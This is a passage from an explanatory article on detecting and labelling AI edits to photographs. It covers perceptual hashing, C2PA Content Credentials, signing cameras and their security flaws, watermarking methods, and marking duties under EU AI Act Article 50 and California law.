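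A perceptual hash instead summarises what the picture looks like. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) introduced one such hash, PDQ, which the company uses to find copies of harmful pictures. PDQ shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values and applies the DCT, the transform that JPEG uses on small blocks, to the whole grid. It keeps the 256 coefficients that describe the coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each coefficient above their median and a 0 for the rest. According to PDQ's documentation, as quoted on the software site pkg.go.dev, two pictures match if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer.

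In a canteen photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each cell of PDQ's grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. The mask for the beer covers about 164 of the 4,096 cells, and the glass itself about 41. The other cells keep their values, so the coarse pattern of light and dark hardly changes. A comparison might come out like this:

| Change to the photograph | SHA-256 bits that change | PDQ bits that change | PDQ match? |
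|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel slightly brighter | About 128 | 0 | Yes |
| Saved again as a JPEG | About 128 | 4 | Yes |
| Water replaced with beer | About 128 | 12 | Yes |
| A different photograph | About 128 | 120 | No |

The PDQ figures are invented, but they fit the published ranges. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many ordinary edits change fewer than 10 percent of a perceptual hash's bits, or at most 25 of PDQ's 256. Most pairs of different pictures differ in more than 30 percent of bits, or at least 77.

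A threshold of 8 bits would catch this beer. It would also reject some harmless copies, such as one somebody had brightened or captioned, and it would miss any edit that changed fewer bits than a re-save. The count depends on brightness, not meaning, so a dark stout would probably change more bits than a pale lager, although either could make the driver lose the job.

If small tiles were hashed separately, the beer would fill most of a tile, but a smaller tile's hash also behaves more like a cryptographic hash, changing with even minor alterations. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested PDQ on a grid of 8 by 8 tiles. The F1 for locating edits was 0.04, because JPEG compression alone changed the tiles' hashes.

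They also tested how well PDQ matches edited pictures to their originals. They changed between 1 and 25 percent of the area of 500 product photographs in various ways, producing 6,000 copies, and searched for each copy's original among nearly 100,000 pictures. PDQ ranked the right original first 74.6 percent of the time. A quarter of the copies had also been cropped, which PDQ handles badly, so cropping may explain most of the failures. This is good performance for PDQ's intended purpose, because a platform looking for copies of a harmful picture wants to find slightly altered ones too. Kazempourradi and colleagues write that such a fingerprint is "by design, not a tamper detector".

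### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials use the strict kind of hash and handle legitimate changes by recording them. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of camera, software and media companies. Under its specification, *Content Credentials*, software combines a cryptographic hash of the picture with assertions, which are statements about matters such as the capture device or the edits someone made. The software puts these in a record called a manifest and then signs it.

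The camera or program signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner. If someone later changes a pixel of the photograph or a word of the manifest, the check fails.

Suppose a colleague photographs the bus driver with a phone that supports the standard. The phone writes and signs a manifest that records that a camera captured the picture. When a newspaper crops the picture, its software adds a second manifest, which lists the crop, refers to the first manifest and contains a hash of the cropped picture. C2PA's implementation guidance gives a similar example, in which a media desk crops a photojournalist's signed photograph and darkens its edges.

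If an AI tool that supports the standard now changes the water to beer, it adds a third manifest. Each record of new content must state its type of source. The value must come from C2PA or from a list by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, according to docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, the documentation for a C2PA software library. A picture generated entirely by AI gets the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". For inpainting and similar edits, the IPTC list has "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means the file combines AI-generated content with other material. The editing tool can also record which region it changed.

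A Content Credentials record doesn't have to say what an edit changed. A viewer might learn only that an AI tool changed part of the picture, and would then have to look for the earlier version. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether a file's history is "good" or "bad". A checker establishes only that the record belongs to the file, has the right form and is unaltered.

Many tools don't support the standard. If one of them edits a photograph but keeps the old manifest, the hash no longer matches and a checker reports the mismatch, as it would after an innocent re-save. If the tool discards the manifest, there is nothing to check. Kazempourradi and colleagues list re-encoding, resizing, screenshots and platforms' upload systems as things that strip a manifest or make it invalid. Because a genuine photograph can easily lose its credentials, a picture without them isn't suspicious,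 and a forger can remove the credentials from an edited one.

### Cameras and phones that sign

By late 2026, several makers sold signing cameras, though mostly expensive models. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still photographs but not video. Individual photographers can now buy a licence to share proof of capture, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. In May, Canon began offering its system to news organisations, first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (Canon, 2026). The system also attaches trusted timestamps to the records.

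Apple announced its own scheme in September 2026. The iPhone 18 Pro has a camera mode called Reference Image, which signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's servers then turn that data into a finished picture and add Apple's signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) presents this as a move away from C2PA, because viewers have to trust Apple's servers.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the feature. Gregory and colleagues at the human rights organisation WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. They wanted to defend genuine pictures more than to expose forgeries. Signatures are better suited to defending genuine pictures, because a photographer accused of faking one can produce the signed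 file, while a forger can simply avoid using signatures.

A signature added at capture is evidence of what the sensor recorded. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that someone could display a fake on a screen and photograph it. Sony tries to prevent this by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image. But if a colleague put a full beer glass next to the driver's plate and photographed them, the signature would still be valid.

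A camera can also sign an image it did not capture. In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let the Z6III sign photographs, a first for the company. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera signed a picture it had not taken, and that the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the result. The cryptography worked as intended, but the camera applied it to the wrong image, and Horshack later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

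Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but left existing certificates in place, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon then emailed registered users to say it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that the service would stay paused while Nikon worked on a fix. It is unclear whether the service has restarted.

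Revocation helps only if checkers look for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified pictures. Revoking all the certificates also affects honest photographers, whose signed pictures relied on them. A trusted timestamp could in principle protect pictures signed before a flaw appeared, but Nikon's flaw came to light so soon after launch that there was probably no safe period.

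Google has had similar trouble to Nikon's, even though its Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated picture with a valid signature from the app. A valid signature is therefore not proof that a photograph is authentic, but it is still useful evidence, especially when the picture desk knows the photographer.

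### Finding a lost record

When a photograph has lost its manifest, a service may be able to find a stored copy of the manifest using a watermark or a fingerprint, which C2PA calls soft bindings. A watermark carries a key to the stored manifest. A fingerprint, such as a perceptual hash, is looked up in a registry. A watermark has to be added before the photograph is published, while a fingerprint also works for photographs in old archives.

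Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that develops provenance software, compared openly available watermarks and fingerprints. They altered product photographs in 35 ways, from JPEG compression to heavy cropping. The TrustMark watermark yielded the right key for 62 percent of the altered copies. A fingerprint based on DINOv2, the image network that DinoLizer also uses, identified 61 percent. At least one of the two methods worked for 69 percent.

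Combining the watermark and the fingerprint added so little because they mostly succeeded on the same copies. The watermark did better with noise, added text and simulated re-photographing, and the fingerprint did better with padding and slight rotation. Neither worked well on large crops or on a picture placed inside a screenshot. The percentages depend on this mix of changes, and a service that received mainly recompressed uploads would do much better.

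False matches matter at least as much, because they attach one photograph's history to another. The fingerprint's threshold was set to target one false match in ten million comparisons. At that rate, an unregistered photograph would produce an average of about 0.01 false matches when compared with the benchmark's 98,985 registered pictures, and one when compared with ten million. TrustMark's detector also reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked images, depending on the version, so a service has to check that the key it reads belongs to a real record.

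The two kinds of binding, watermarks and fingerprints, can interfere with each other. Adding a TrustMark watermark changed one fingerprint, the ISCC code, so much that 62 percent of marked pictures no longer matched their originals, compared with 0.3 percent for another fingerprint, PDQ. A service that uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

Once a service has found the original, software can look for the edit by comparing the two pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned each edited copy with its original, slightly blurred the difference between them and marked the areas where it was large. The average F1 was 0.75 when they supplied the correct original and 0.69 when they used a DINOv2 fingerprint to find it. Replaced text was easiest to locate, at 0.93, and inpainting by a neural network was hardest, at 0.56, because filling an area of plain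 background can change very few pixels.

The tests used LaMa for inpainting and did not include images that had been fully regenerated. In those images the background would also differ slightly from the original, so the cut-off might need adjusting.

Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that a match should be treated only as a pointer to a possible record. Someone who understands a fingerprinting method can defeat it, and can sometimes make an unrelated picture match. A matched record for the canteen photograph would be a reason to open the stored original and look at the glass.

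### Watermarks that break where the picture changes

A watermark can also reveal an edit without a registry or a stored original. *EditGuard* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that hides a short string of bits and a second image, such as a plain blue rectangle, in a photograph. The bits identify the owner and are meant to survive changes, while the hidden image is meant to break wherever the photograph changes.

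To check the photograph, a network extracts the hidden image and compares it with the known original, a pure blue with a red, green and blue value of (0, 0, 255). On the untouched wall behind the driver, it might recover (4, 6, 247), which is very close. The inpainting model generated the beer without any hidden blue, so the network might recover (96, 120, 88) there. Marking every pixel that differs from the original blue by more than a set amount gives a map of the edit.

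Unlike the localizers tested on TGIF2, EditGuard doesn't need to learn the traces of any particular generator. It detects where the blue watermark is missing, whether the new pixels came from Stable Diffusion, a newer model or another photograph. Zhang, Li and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.9 on edits by several inpainting methods, including ones based on Stable Diffusion.

Compression and noise also damage the hidden image. *OmniGuard* (2025), by an overlapping team, tries to fix this by training a network on degraded images to examine both the recovered watermark and the picture itself. It can also hide a different image in each photograph. The team reports an F1 score 20.7 percent higher than EditGuard's under noisy conditions. It also reports a PSNR 4.25 dB higher between marked pictures and their originals, which means the mark is harder to see.

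Watermark Anything, one of the systems in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, divides a picture into marked and unmarked regions and can read separate 32-bit messages from small areas. A beer pasted into a marked photograph should then show up as an unmarked patch.

These methods suit pasted-back output, which EditGuard's design assumes. In fully regenerated output, the hidden blue may be damaged everywhere, so the map could show that the file was changed but not where.

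### What ordinary editing does to a watermark

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, argue that diffusion editing can weaken a watermark even when nobody intends to remove it. An invisible watermark has to be faint, and many editors begin by adding a lot of noise to the photograph. If an editor works directly on pixels and adds noise until *ᾱ* is 0.25, as in the earlier example, a watermark that shifted pixels by two brightness levels now shifts them by only one, while the noise is roughly 110 levels.

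A decoder can average over many pixels, so the mark remains detectable at first. But the denoiser then rebuilds a natural-looking picture. It isn't trained to restore a faint pattern that natural pictures lack, so it treats the mark as noise to remove.

Qi and colleagues call the figures in their tables hypothetical, so they are making an argument rather than reporting measurements. Other work also supports their argument. In *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection*, Kim, Baek and Park (2026) treat 5 to 30 wrong bits out of 100 as realistic after an edit with the instruction editor InstructPix2Pix, even though their watermark uses VINE, a system built to withstand such edits.

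How much of the watermark survives should depend on the output type. If the tool pastes the original pixels back outside the mask, the watermark is lost only under the mask, so the canteen photograph would keep it in 96 percent of the frame. If a blending tool outputs the fully regenerated image, the watermark outside the edit loses only what the autoencoder discards. If an editor redraws the whole picture from a typed request, the watermark could be lost anywhere in the frame.

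An ownership mark that survives editing can mislead viewers. If someone pastes a beer into a newspaper's photograph and the newspaper's mark is still readable, the false picture appears to come from the newspaper. The mark identifies the source, but it can't also show that every part of the picture is authentic.

### Signing what a photograph shows

Some researchers have tried to sign a photograph's content instead of its exact pixels, so that the photograph still passes the check after cropping but fails if its meaning changes. *PROVES* (Xie, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2021) presents such a system for faces and for whether a scene is indoors or outdoors.

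The camera signs a SHA-256 hash of the raw pixels and sends the picture to a trusted server, which the researchers call a notary. The notary checks the signature and finds the faces. A face-recognition network describes each face as a list of numbers, and another network labels the scene. The notary signs these descriptions, the positions of the faces and the label, and the camera stores the result in the file's metadata.

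When the picture appears on a website, a browser extension sends it back to the notary, which repeats the analysis. The notary looks for faces whose descriptions are similar enough to the signed ones and checks that they are in the same arrangement, allowing for scaling, cropping and small rotations. If a face is missing, the notary returns a warning if a crop removed that part of the frame, or an alert if the face should still be in the frame.

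Xie and colleagues report few errors in either direction for faces. The indoor or outdoor check was easier to fool with deliberately altered pictures, but retraining on such pictures made it considerably more robust. The signed description is also ordinary metadata, so the notary cannot verify a photograph if uploading it strips that metadata.

The beer edit would pass, and so would an edit that moved the driver to a pub, because the driver has the same face and is still indoors. The tearful version of the arrest photograph might pass too, since a network trained to recognise people should match the same woman whether or not she is crying. Xie and colleagues say the system could cover other objects, but someone would have to decide to include drinks before the picture was taken.

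### A description hidden in the pixels

Kim and colleagues hide a compact description of the whole photograph in its watermark instead of relying on a fixed list of objects. CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match text, converts the photograph into 512 numbers. A small network reduces these to 100, and the system keeps only their signs, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. VINE then embeds these 100 bits in the photograph.

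To check a later copy, the system reads the watermark's bits and turns each one into a positive or negative number of typical size for its position. A decoder then expands these into an approximation of the original 512 numbers, which the system compares with CLIP's description of the copy. Kim and colleagues flipped up to 10 random bits during training to prepare the decoder for damaged watermarks.

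The experiment used 8,000 images: 4,000 ordinary news pictures, 2,000 violent ones and 2,000 sexual ones, with a fifth held back for testing. The cosine similarity between the original and recovered descriptions averaged 0.83 with every bit intact, where 1 is a perfect match. It was still 0.83 with 5 flipped bits and fell to 0.72 with 30. The best alternative scored 0.83 and 0.70, so the gain was modest. The flips were random, whereas real edits may damage some bits more than others.

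A second network measures whether a picture has moved towards violent or sexual content. It sorted test pictures into normal, violent and sexual with 98 percent accuracy, but those pictures were unedited. Kim and colleagues traced one edit that added violence to a normal picture. Adding the watermark moved the picture's description by 1.98 units, and after the edit the description was 4.65 units from the original and closer to the violent group. The network still classified the picture as normal, and Kim and colleagues present the shift as an early warning. One example can't show how often harmless edits would set off the same warning, and the watermark alone caused a shift more than two-fifths as large.

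The paper acknowledges several gaps in its method, which may miss added text that leaves the scene unchanged and doesn't cover political misinformation. The method shows movement towards a category but not how extreme the content is. The paper also says stronger editors, such as Google's Gemini, will probably damage more of the watermark.

The beer would also be hard to catch because, for ordinary news pictures, the recovered description has an average similarity of only 0.79 to the original even when nobody has edited anything. Suppose swapping the drink leaves CLIP's description 0.95 similar to what it was. If the two errors are unrelated, the similarity between the recovered description and the edited picture would be about 0.79 × 0.95, or 0.75. That drop of 0.04 is smaller than the standard deviation for unedited pictures, which is 0.06, so it would look like normal variation.

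An earlier method, SWIFT, hides a representation of the photograph's caption instead. This caption could expose the new drink if it mentioned a glass of water, but "a bus driver eating lunch in a canteen" would fit both the original and the edited photograph.

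## Article 50 of the EU AI Act: when an AI edit must be marked

Google and OpenAI began marking their AI-made pictures voluntarily, but Article 50 of the 2024 AI Act now makes marking a legal duty in the European Union. Tools must mark edited photographs as well as wholly synthetic pictures, except when the edits are routine and don't change the picture's meaning.

### Providers and deployers

The Act gives separate duties to providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. If a newspaper edits a photograph with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer.

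Article 50(2) requires providers to put a "machine-readable" mark on whatever their systems produce, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. Software must be able to read the mark, but viewers don't have to see it, so a watermark or signed metadata can qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty covers pictures that mix human and AI content, such as a photograph with one inpainted glass. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

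The duty does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it doesn't substantially alter the input "or the semantics thereof". "Semantics" here means roughly what it does in "semantic edit". There is also an exception for criminal investigations.

Deployers have a different duty, under Article 50(4), to disclose deep fakes. The Act defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles real people, objects, places, entities or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". According to the European Commission, a picture can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

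Private individuals have no such duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A colleague who adds a beer to the bus driver's lunch and posts the result out of spite would not have to label it, although the tool's provider would still have to mark the file. A newspaper that only republished the picture would not be a deployer either, because it did not use the AI system. The bus company would be a deployer if it made the edit for a disciplinary file.

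### Dust, bystanders, faces and buildings

Here is how the two duties apply to four common edits, going by the Commission's guidelines:

| Edit | Must the provider mark it? | Must a professional user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dust spots left by a dirty lens | No | No |
| Remove a bystander | If it changes the meaning | If it could mislead viewers |
| Make a calm face tearful | Yes | Yes, if viewers could take it as real |
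| Add damage to a building | Yes | Yes, if viewers could take it as real |

Removing dust is the easiest case, because the European Commission names it as an exempt edit. The spots were on the camera, not in the canteen, so removing them makes the photograph a better record of the scene, even if an inpainting model generates the replacement pixels. But if a speck in the sky was a distant drone, the same edit removes part of the scene.

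It is harder to decide when the removal of a bystander must be marked. Providers must mark the removal of a person when it "changes meaning and substance of the content", which implies that some removals don't need marking. For deployers, the Commission gives removing a passer-by as an example of a background edit that may be too minor to create a deep fake, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic pictures may be different. A stranger can probably be removed from a holiday beach photograph without a label. In a photograph of an arrest, though, the stranger may be a witness, and removing the colleague across the table from the canteen photograph could make it look as though the driver was drinking alone.

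The guidelines require a mark on any "substantial facial modification" and count a person's expressions among the things a deep fake can imitate. The tears added to the arrest photograph would easily qualify, but the White House posted it in January, before either duty applied. Calling such a picture a meme might not help much. Satire must still be disclosed, and a lighter form of disclosure is allowed only if viewers can plainly see that it is satire. The Commission applies the ordinary rule to pictures that are both informative and creative.

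Whether a smaller change is "substantial" can be unclear because the Commission does not define the term with a measurement. Photographers routinely edit group portraits to open the eyes of someone who blinked, but closing a bus driver's eyes at the wheel changes about as many pixels and makes the driver look asleep.

Adding damage to a building is a clearer case. Buildings count as "objects" in the definition of a deep fake, and the guidelines require marks on composites that change how a picture represents objects, events or facts. If AI made the picture of the damaged Carlisle Bridge, the provider would have to mark the same edit today. Anyone who made it professionally and presented it as real would also have to label it. The same damage in a disaster film might not be a deep fake, because the audience doesn't expect a true record.

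Removing damage from a photograph can mislead people too. The Commission treats an AI-generated picture of a product as a deep fake if it makes the product look better than it is and could mislead buyers. An estate agent who erased a crack from a photograph of a house would be doing something similar. PayTechLaw uses AI-altered photographs of an empty apartment to illustrate when the EU's label for partly modified pictures applies.

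### Why a pixel limit wouldn't work

A limit on changed pixels would misclassify some edits, though it would be easier to apply than a test of meaning. If the law exempted any edit that changed less than 5 percent of the picture, the driver's beer, with its 4 percent mask, would not have to be marked. Converting a black-and-white photograph to colour would have to be marked because it changes nearly every pixel, yet the European Commission lists it as exempt. A lower limit would require a mark for the beer but also for a larger number of harmless repairs, and no limit could distinguish between the two edits to the eyes.

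The number of changed pixels also depends on the software. Adding the same beer changes 4 percent of the pixels if the software pastes the edited area back into the original photograph, and nearly all of them if it regenerates the whole image. The driver appears to be drinking in both versions, so the legal answer should be the same.

A court could read the Act more strictly. This exception covers only edits that substantially alter neither the input nor its semantics, so redrawing a whole frame could count as a substantial alteration even if the meaning stays the same. The Commission instead recommends assessing each case individually, considering the format, the type of content and any change to its "meaning, style or intent".

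Some of its examples are hard to reconcile with that approach. Standard editing isn't supposed to generate new content, but the exempt list includes completing the edges of an image and filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio. Extending a photograph of a protest sideways could add an empty street where a crowd stood. Even colourisation can mislead if the model gives a flag or a uniform the wrong colour. The list covers "non-substantive" edits, so these misleading edits would presumably lose the exemption, but a tool that treated every extension or colourisation as exempt would leave them unmarked.

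### What applies in December 2026

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their outputs. This extension came from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The extension has now ended, so older image generators must comply too. Deployers had no extra time to start labelling deep fakes.

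Nobody has to mark pictures made before 2 August, so unmarked edits will remain in circulation for years. Authorities can fine a company that breaches either duty up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes one way to comply. It calls for providers of image tools to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, since neither is reliable enough alone. The IPTC (2026) notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of this metadata. Providers who sign the code must also try to preserve metadata already attached to pictures their systems edit, which could keep a camera's signed record available after an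 AI edit.

The code requires little detail about partly edited pictures. The metadata must state that AI generated or manipulated the content. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the type of edit, such as object removal, and they allow checking tools to show where the changes are, but both are optional. A check of the canteen photograph could therefore comply with the code while reporting only that AI was involved, without mentioning the glass.

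Visible labels can be more specific. The EU offers deployers a free icon with the letters "AI" and the word "MODIFIED" for partly edited content, and another with "GENERATED" for content made entirely by AI. In user tests, people found icons clearer when they included such a word. The code also encourages deployers to say what was changed, such as a face.

Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The localizers' poor results on regenerated images and the whole-image detectors' failures on pasted-back ones support that judgement. Providers may offer forensic tools as an extra and may show the results only to verified experts.

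About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX. Adobe and Stability AI are not on the published list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they comply.

### California's rules for altered images

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 starts to apply. The act covers providers of generative AI systems that have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state.

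These providers must offer a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The EU code also requires free detection tools, but lets signatories with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the tool is expensive to run.

California's law is less clear than the EU's about altered images. Providers must let users add a visible disclosure to content that the system "created or altered". A hidden disclosure is mandatory in AI-generated content "created by" the system. This hidden disclosure must name the system that "created or altered" the content, which suggests that lawmakers had edits in mind. It is therefore debatable whether a real photograph with one inpainted glass needs the hidden disclosure.

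The statute has no counterpart to the EU's exception for standard editing, so a provider can't avoid its duties by arguing that an edit was routine. It also doesn't require a professional user to label a deep fake. AB 853 adds duties for other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must check posted content for standard provenance data and show users what they find. Makers of cameras and phones must offer a hidden record of capture on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028.

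### Too many marks or too few

Makers of editing tools have reason to want a broad exception. In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". A news photographer who used AI to remove sensor dust could likewise come under suspicion if the software marked the file. If most photographs end up marked, a mark will also be less informative.

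A broad exception would be worse for someone like the driver, because a small edit can do the most damage when the rest of the photograph is real. The provider is the first to judge whether its own tool's edits are minor, and it may prefer not to put AI marks on its customers' pictures. The European Commission closes the most obvious loophole by applying the exception to each output rather than to the whole tool. The provider of an eraser tool can leave a dust repair unmarked, but must mark the removal of a person if it changes the picture's meaning.

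That is difficult for software. It can probably distinguish dust from a person, but it can't predict that a photograph of someone's lunch will be used as evidence in a disciplinary hearing. The safest course for a provider is to mark every edit, which Article 50 doesn't forbid. This would affect photographers less than Meta's label did, because the mark is hidden and only deep fakes need a visible one. But a check would still give the same result for a dust repair as for a beer, unless the provider also recorded the type of edit. Making that record compulsory would probably help both sides more than redrawing the exception, because a photographer could show that the software had only removed dust, and the driver could show that it had replaced an object.
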